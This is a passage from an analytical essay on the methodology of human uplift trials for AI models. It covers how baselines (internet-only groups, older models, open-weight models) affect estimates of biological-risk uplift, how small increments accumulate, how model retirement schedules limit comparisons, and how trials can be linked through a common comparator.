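| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Listed as an arm | Opus 4.6 listed as an arm, Opus 4.5 from an earlier trial |

Anthropic kept the internet-only group in the virology trial but changed how it used the results. In February it stopped quoting the uplift ratio for that trial and tightened the definition of a notable result from fewer than 4.5 critical failures to fewer than 1.8. Two months later, Mythos Preview's 4.3 was the first result that would have met the old threshold. Anthropic explains that the new threshold better reflects the bottlenecks people would face in putting a protocol into practice. This is reasonable, since one critical failure is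 probably enough to ruin a protocol. Still, a reader who checked only whether each model met the threshold in force at the time would have missed the change in Mythos Preview's result.

Anthropic reports no internet-only group in another Mythos Preview trial. All ten participants had the new model, and expert graders judged the results "consistent with prior model generations". This comparison with older models rests on the graders' judgment, and the trial does not estimate the new model's total effect or its increment over older models.

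The cards for Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview include no counterpart to the May 2025 novice trial. One likely reason is that the trial's question lost practical importance. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons. The open question now is how much the models help experts.

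### Absolute risk and added risk

Uplift over the internet informs decisions about absolute risk, such as whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger protections. Anthropic sets its thresholds relative to the tools of 2023, and an internet-only group is a rough substitute for those. Uplift over an older model helps estimate what releasing a new one would change if the older model is already available.

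Some of Anthropic's 2026 conclusions rely on the second kind of reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model, and Anthropic makes the same argument for Claude Sonnet 5. If a stronger model is already in use with adequate safeguards, releasing a weaker one with equally good safeguards should add little risk. But any mistake in the decision to release the stronger model carries over to the weaker one. The argument also fails if the stronger model is available only to a few customers or has better safeguards. The trials can't settle this, because they compare models without the safeguards that the public versions have.

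A series of small increments can also add up to a large total. If each release multiplies the score by r, then after n further releases:

total uplift = first model's uplift × rⁿ

Suppose people with only the internet score 25%, the first model raises this to 35%, and each later model improves on the one before by 15%. These figures are invented, except for the 25% and the 2.8× threshold.

| Release | Score | Uplift over the previous model | Uplift over internet only |
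|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | – | 1.40× |
| 2 | 40% | 1.15× | 1.61× |
| 3 | 46% | 1.15× | 1.85× |
| 4 | 53% | 1.15× | 2.13× |
| 5 | 61% | 1.15× | 2.45× |
| 6 | 70% | 1.15× | 2.82× |

The sixth model crosses the threshold although no model was much better than the one before. Small trials would probably miss every one of these increments. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting them takes about 40 to 130 people per group, and Anthropic's groups had around ten. Five system cards in a row could truthfully report no significant improvement on the previous model while total uplift doubled.

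Anthropic's figures from the novice trial form a short chain of this kind. Sonnet 3.7, rescored with the newer rubric, had an uplift of 1.53×. Sonnet 4 was 1.11 times better than that, and Opus 4 was 1.49 times better than Sonnet 4:

1.53 × 1.11 × 1.49 ≈ 2.53

The change from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 looks negligible and, with groups this small, could well be due to chance. A policy that approved any model within, say, 20% of its predecessor would have rejected Opus 4 but approved every model in the invented series.

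In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic warns of a "frog-boiling effect" in one of its automated biology tests, "where gradual changes mask the crossing of important thresholds", and does not treat the test as strong evidence against ASL-4. The same caution should apply to uplift trials that only compare each model with the previous one. As of June 2026, Anthropic still judged Claude Mythos 5 to be below its threshold for help with novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

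Ratios of scores are an imperfect measure of risk. They are limited near the top of the scale, because if one model's users score 80%, the next model's users can score at most 1.25 times as high. They also don't reflect which improvements matter in practice. If a single critical failure is enough to ruin a protocol, cutting the number of failures from nine to four still leaves it unusable, and only removing the last one makes it work. A small final improvement in a series could therefore matter more than all the earlier ones.

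### What outsiders ask of the reporting

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for how developers report tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The standard concerns only the quality of the reporting, so a badly designed test could still satisfy it. Its first version covers benchmarks, which are fixed question sets that models answer alone, and an appendix gives preliminary guidance on human uplift studies. McCaslin and colleagues mention the Claude 4 trial and consider such trials potentially very valuable, but warn that they may be less valuable if outsiders cannot scrutinize the methods.

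Several of STREAM's criteria for benchmarks apply equally to trials with people. Developers should identify the exact model version and the safeguards active during the test, give measures of uncertainty, describe the human comparison group and its recruitment, state how far graders agreed, and explain which results would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic's account of the Claude 4 trial partly meets these criteria. It names the grader and the firms that supplied participants, states that the safeguards were off, and gives numerical thresholds. But it gives group sizes only as a range, does not define "±", does not report agreement between graders, and identifies the Sonnet 4 version only as an earlier snapshot. The Mythos Preview card improves on this by giving the size of every arm.

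Anthropic does not appear to have published a direct reply to STREAM. In the Claude 4 card, published before STREAM, Anthropic says it withholds some thresholds and results because they are sensitive, and shares the complete assessment with its outside testing partners. McCaslin and colleagues accept that developers must keep some details private, and recommend giving these to an independent body and printing a statement from it in the report. Secrecy can't explain all the gaps, though, because knowing what a margin of error means would not help an attacker.

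In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision to release that model under ASL-3 but thought Anthropic's evaluation process was breaking down and would not reliably give the right answer for later models.

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) criticize assessments by OpenAI and Anthropic for relying on qualitative judgments without control groups, randomization or predefined statistical thresholds. This may be fair criticism of some earlier assessments, but the 2025 Claude trials had internet-only control groups and numerical thresholds. The statistical criticism is stronger, because Anthropic compared averages with its thresholds and did not say how it would account for chance variation.

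Gupta and colleagues' design has three groups. One plans without a model on the first day and revises its plans with a model on the second. The other two take part only on the first day, one with a model and one without. Comparing the plans written from scratch with and without the model gives its total effect over public tools. For revisions, Gupta and colleagues compare each person's second plan with the first. But nobody revises without a model, so the measured gain includes whatever a second day of work would have added anyway. A group that revised its plans with an older model would have the same extra day, and the difference between the two groups' gains would be the newer model's added effect over the older one.

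## How quickly a baseline model goes out of date

Gupta and colleagues' design has no older-model group. Adding one would require choosing a particular older model, and that choice starts to go out of date before the trial has finished. The developer may withdraw the model, after which nobody can repeat the comparison. People may stop using it, so the trial measures the gain from an upgrade nobody is considering. Or a newer release may overtake the tested model, so the trial measures the benefit of a model that used to be the best available. Models released since May 2025 have typically been the newest in their line for about two months, and have stayed in the ChatGPT app for four to six months and in the interfaces that researchers use for 12 to 17 months.

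### When developers withdraw a model

Most people use a model through an app such as ChatGPT. Programmers, including researchers who build their own chat window for a trial, send requests through an application programming interface (API). Developers withdraw models from the app and the API at very different times. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 (*Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026). Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reported that OpenAI planned to remove the model from ChatGPT on 14 October, less than six months after its release, but would keep it available through the API.

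Other recent models were available in ChatGPT for similar lengths of time. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were due to leave on 13 February, and GPT-5.1 followed on 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026). The Decoder gave 26 August as the last day for o3, an earlier reasoning model. The API dates in the table come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* and from a later OpenAI list with end dates up to April 2027.

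| Model and release | Months in ChatGPT | Months in the API |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 21 | 29 (first version) |
| o3, April 2025 | 16 | 20 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 6 | 16 |
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | 4 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 6 | no end date set |

Claude models last about as long in the API. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives lifespans of 12 months for Opus 4.1, 13 for Opus 4 and 14 for Sonnet 4.5, counted from the dates in the models' names. Earlier models lasted longer. Haiku 3 lasted 25 months and, according to the tracking site endoflife.date, Claude 1.0 lasted about 20.

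Model lifetimes seem to be getting shorter, but the figures for retired models exaggerate the trend. A model released in late 2025 can be among them only if it was retired quickly, because otherwise it would still be running.

Researchers planning a trial also need to know how much notice developers give before retiring a model. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for public models, and every notice it gave in 2026 was 60 to 62 days. OpenAI's policy promises at least six months for generally available models, three for specialized variants and as little as two weeks for previews. In October 2026, however, it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Retirement is more likely to disrupt the older-model arm than the arm with the tested model, because the older model is closer to retirement when the trial starts.

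Researchers can no longer repeat several of the comparisons described earlier through OpenAI's ordinary API. OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003, the control model in Schoenegger and colleagues' forecasting trial, on 4 January 2024, a month before the paper's first draft appeared. It shut down both models in Padmakumar and He's essay trial on the same day, and scheduled davinci-002, its replacement for the original base model, to shut down in September 2026. DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, which Jahani and colleagues compared, shut down in May 2026.

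The shortest notice was three days. OpenAI's entry for its Codex programming models is dated 20 March 2023 and lists a shutdown on 23 March. One of those models, code-davinci-002, appears again with a shutdown date of 4 January 2024, so some access evidently continued, but a team in the middle of a study could not have counted on that.

Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires models, researchers lose "access to models for ongoing and comparative studies". It has committed to preserving the models and hopes to make past ones available again. The one notable exception to its usual practice so far is Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026 but kept in the app for paying users and offered through the API on request. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Amazon and Google also set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they host,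 so a baseline model that Anthropic has retired may still be available from one of them.

A baseline model that is still available can become hard to run at the same settings as a newer model. Padmakumar and He used the same high randomness setting for both of their models. Anthropic's models from Claude 4.7 onwards accept only the default randomness setting, so a similar trial could not run an older Claude and one of these newer models at the same high value.

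### Baselines that researchers can keep

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download, so a research team that saves a copy can run the model for as long as the team has suitable hardware. The team would also need to save the prompt format and the software that ran the model, since changes to either can alter the answers. Both CodeLlama models in RealHumanEval are open-weight. The trial's third model, GPT-3.5, is not, and OpenAI scheduled the last GPT-3.5 versions to end in September and October 2026.

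If a company's staff all use GPT-5, the company learns little about its next upgrade from a comparison with a downloaded open-weight model such as Llama. An open-weight arm is more useful as a constant reference that several trials can share, alongside a second arm with the model people use.

Researchers who run a trial in a consumer app have even less control, because the model can change while its label stays the same. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT in June 2026, existing conversations continued on GPT-5.5, according to Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026). ShaggyBeats complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?*, that a reasoning setting had moved to a newer model without warning.

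Paskov and colleagues note that an update reaching every participant at once may leave a comparison valid, although the trial then measures exposure to a changing system. In a trial with an older-model arm, a forced upgrade would probably reach only that arm. In the invented trial, tasks take 48 minutes with the older model and 40 with the newer one. If the app switches the older-model group to the newer model for the last four of twelve weeks, that group's average becomes ⅔ × 48 + ⅓ × 40 = 45.3 minutes, and the reported time saving from the newer model falls from 8 minutes to 5.3. Using the API to call a pinned version, which is a fixed and dated release, prevents this.

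### How long a model stays the newest

Anthropic gives each active model an earliest possible retirement date, which appears to fall exactly one year after release. Subtracting a year gives release dates of 5 February 2026 for Opus 4.6, 16 April for Opus 4.7, 28 May for Opus 4.8, 24 July for Opus 5 and 22 September for Opus 5.5. The first four were therefore the newest Opus model for 70, 42, 57 and 60 days respectively, or about eight weeks on average. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Sol, according to endoflife.date.

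A trial can easily last longer than eight weeks, and a new model version may come out in that time, but the new version doesn't necessarily give people noticeably more help. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which is roughly two points every eight weeks. For comparison, GPT-4 and o1, released 21 months apart, differ by about 16 points.

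The benefit of such a small step would be hard to detect in a trial of ordinary size, which is a reason to choose a baseline about a year older than the tested model. The index is only a rough guide, because benchmark scores poorly predicted how much users gained in Merali's consulting experiment and in RealHumanEval.

Sometimes a newer model can do nearly all of a task that an older model only helped people with. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly assigned employees without robotics experience to two teams and asked both to program a robot dog. One team had Claude Opus 4.1, and the other had only the internet. On the four tasks that both teams finished, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the other took 361. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, gave the same four tasks to Opus 4.7, which finished them in under ten minutes working almost alone,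 with a researcher to connect the laptop and approve commands.

The original saving of 180 minutes was an imprecise estimate because there was only one team per condition. The later result doesn't show how much Opus 4.7 would have helped a team, because no team used it. The model also still failed to steer the ball back to base using its own program. Even so, an employer who used the 2025 result as a guide to staffing such a project would have been badly out of date by June 2026, when the relevant question was whether the beginners needed to do the programming at all.

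### From the first session to publication

From June to August 2025, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues ran a trial of physical laboratory (wet-lab) work that compared 153 novices with and without language models on tasks related to virology. They published the results in February 2026, about eight months after the first session and six after the last, which is quick for a trial of this size. The design is even older, because they registered the trial beforehand.

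OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, in the trial's final month and too late for the trial to use it. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, before the results appeared later that month. At Epoch's pace, eight months of progress adds about nine points, more than half the gap between GPT-4 and o1.

Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in how many people completed the main set of tasks. A null result like this goes out of date faster than a positive one. If an older model clearly helped people, a newer one probably helps them at least as much. But if the older model made no detectable difference, the newer one might help a great deal or not at all, and the old trial doesn't show which.

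Using an older model as the baseline tightens the schedule. Suppose a team registers a trial with a baseline that is already eight months old, collects data from month 2 to month 5 and publishes in month 11. If the baseline is available for as long as GPT-5, with six months in the app and 16 in the API, it left the app two months before registration and leaves the API in month 8. The team can finish its planned sessions through the API, but it could not run twenty more participants if a reviewer asked for them in month 9.

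One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees described reviewers asking why a study didn't try some other model. Testing that model in a trial requires recruiting new participants, whereas a benchmark can be rerun on it overnight.

### When people have stopped using the baseline

Use of a model declines before its developer withdraws it. OpenAI described models it began retiring in September 2025 as having "declining usage", yet some of them stayed in the API for another year. A researcher could have used one as a baseline in the summer of 2026 without technical difficulty, but the trial would have measured the effect of an upgrade that almost everyone had already made.

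The no-AI arm has the same problem in some occupations. METR began its second study of software developers in August 2025, and by the following February it no longer trusted the results. Developers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR announced that it would change the design.

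Withholding the tasks where AI helps most lowers the estimate of how much time it saves. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 50% on the other half, for an average of 30%. If she withholds half of the 50% tasks, twice as many 10% tasks as 50% tasks remain, and the average saving falls to (2 × 10 + 50) ÷ 3 ≈ 23%. The people who joined may also have been those who least minded working without AI.

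An older-model arm would avoid refusals to participate only if its model were recent enough. Someone used to a coding agent might refuse to work with a 2023 chatbot for the same reason she refuses to work without AI.

People's skill with AI changes too. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that repeating a study with the same people six months later would give different results simply because they had become more familiar with language models. Another thought that a complete novice might gain little from a model at first but succeed with it after half a year of learning.

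Paskov and colleagues' interviewees wanted studies to distinguish how well people perform with a model today from how well they would perform with it after several more years of practice. Readers often confuse the two, and the second matters more for safety. A short trial can measure only the first, even if the researchers keep the versions of both models fixed.

Another option is to let the comparison group use whatever it normally uses, as Bean and colleagues did in their medical trial. This comparison stays current without researchers having to update it. But people's usual tools in 2026 differ from those in 2024, so researchers need to record which models participants used, and how often, for anyone to interpret the result later.

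### Fixed and moving baselines

A developer can compare each new model with a fixed reference point or with whatever people already have, and OpenAI has done both. Under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities, OpenAI measures some risks against the tools available in 2021. When it released open-weight models in August 2025, it compared them with open models that other developers had published.

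A fixed baseline shows when small increases from one model to the next have added up to a large one. Anthropic's series of biological-risk trials illustrated the danger of overlooking this accumulation, which one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called a "boiling frog" problem. A fixed baseline also prevents a developer from justifying a new release by comparing it only with its previous one.

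Researchers can't recreate a 2021 baseline by limiting today's participants to the internet, because those participants may read web pages written by AI and see AI summaries above their search results, and they bring along whatever they have learned from chatbots. Suppose that people with 2021 tools would have scored 25% on a planning task, today's internet-only group scores 35%, and people with the new model score 70%. Uplift is then 2.8× against the 2021 baseline but 2× against today's internet-only group, which is the only one of the two that researchers can test. If a policy defines uplift against the 2021 baseline, a developer that reports the 2× figure understates the risk.

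A moving baseline suits a decision about what one release would change. The case for it is strongest when the baseline model is open-weight, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. If a published model can already do something dangerous, publishing another with the same ability adds little. The case is weaker when the baseline model runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can withdraw it or tighten its safeguards. After that, the new model's improvement over the old one no longer measures what the new one adds to the world.

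Even with open models, several developers can each show truthfully that they added little to the capabilities others had released, while total capability rises and no developer is held responsible for the increase. I think this makes a moving baseline a poor choice as the only test for severe risks, though a good one for a company buying software.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also notes that many capability thresholds refer to increases in human ability without specifying whether the comparison group already has AI. Depending on which is meant, the same model could cross such a threshold or stay well below it.

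Researchers can use two baselines by running a three-arm trial that includes both no AI and an older model. Where that is too expensive, one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recommended staggered product launches. Companies often can't give a new model to everyone at once, and if who waits depends on capacity or geography, the people still using the current model provide a realistic, up-to-date baseline. However, they aren't a randomized group, and people in the first region to get the new model may differ from those in the last.

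### Linking trials through a common comparator

Separate trials can still provide evidence about models that never met in the same trial if they share a condition, called a common comparator. Imagine that one trial compares models A and B, and a later trial with different people compares B and C:

| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 48 minutes | – |
| Model B | 40 minutes | 36 minutes |
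| Model C | – | 30 minutes |

Subtracting across the trials would give C a lead of 48 − 30 = 18 minutes over A. But people using B were four minutes faster in the second trial, perhaps because they had more practice or easier tasks, and that has nothing to do with C. Linking uses only the differences within each trial:

C compared with A = (48 − 40) + (36 − 30) = 8 + 6 = 14 minutes saved

The uncertainty also adds up. If each difference has a standard error of 3 minutes, the linked estimate has a standard error of √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 minutes, and its 95% interval runs from about 6 to 22 minutes. For the linked estimate to be as precise as one direct trial of A and C, each of the two linked trials would need twice as many participants as the direct trial, or four times as many in total. Linking therefore makes sense mainly when the trials already exist.

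The method requires B's 8-minute lead over A in the first trial to be the lead B would have had among the second trial's participants, though the two samples don't have to work at the same speed. The lead may differ even if the models don't change. If faster people save the same percentage of time rather than the same number of minutes, B's lead in the second sample would be 7.2 minutes, because 36 is five-sixths of 43.2. The linked saving would then be 13.2 minutes.

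Jahani and colleagues' picture experiment shows that an increment can be unstable. DALL-E 3's lead over DALL-E 2 was about 70% larger with prompts written by DALL-E 3 users than with prompts written by DALL-E 2 users. As people get used to newer models and write prompts to suit them, the measured gap between the same two models could grow. Researchers can check for this if a later trial compares A and C directly, or if both trials collect enough information on participants' experience to compare similar people.

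The common comparator also has to be available for both trials. Given the lifetimes above, a model that runs only on its developer's servers can link trials for perhaps a year or a year and a half, and an open-weight model can do so for much longer. A no-AI arm cannot be retired, but people's ability to work without AI, and their willingness to try, may change. Merali's thirteen-model design depends less on any one comparator, although its slope still comes from one set of people at one time.

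### Two trials with law students

In 2023, Jonathan Choi, Amy Monahan and Daniel Schwarcz tested whether GPT-4 helped law students with four legal tasks. The students worked much faster with it, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and not on every task. Schwarcz and other colleagues later ran a trial with six tasks and three conditions: no AI, a legal research tool called Vincent AI, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. They reported in 2025 that both AI tools significantly improved quality, in contrast to the earlier GPT-4 results.

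The difference may reflect the tasks and the students as well as any advantage of o1-preview over GPT-4. Both trials had a no-AI arm as a common comparator, and the newer model may well have been better. But the trials used different tasks, and the benefit varied greatly by task. The significant productivity gains with o1-preview ranged from about 34% to 140%. A different choice of tasks could therefore make two equally useful models appear to differ greatly. The students in the second trial had probably also had more practice with chatbots.

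Repeating some of the GPT-4 trial's tasks in the second trial would have made the link between the two more credible, and including a GPT-4 arm would have directly measured the added effect of o1-preview. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and, after three months' notice, shut it down in the API on 28 July 2025, so researchers had less than eleven months in which they could randomly assign students to the two models.
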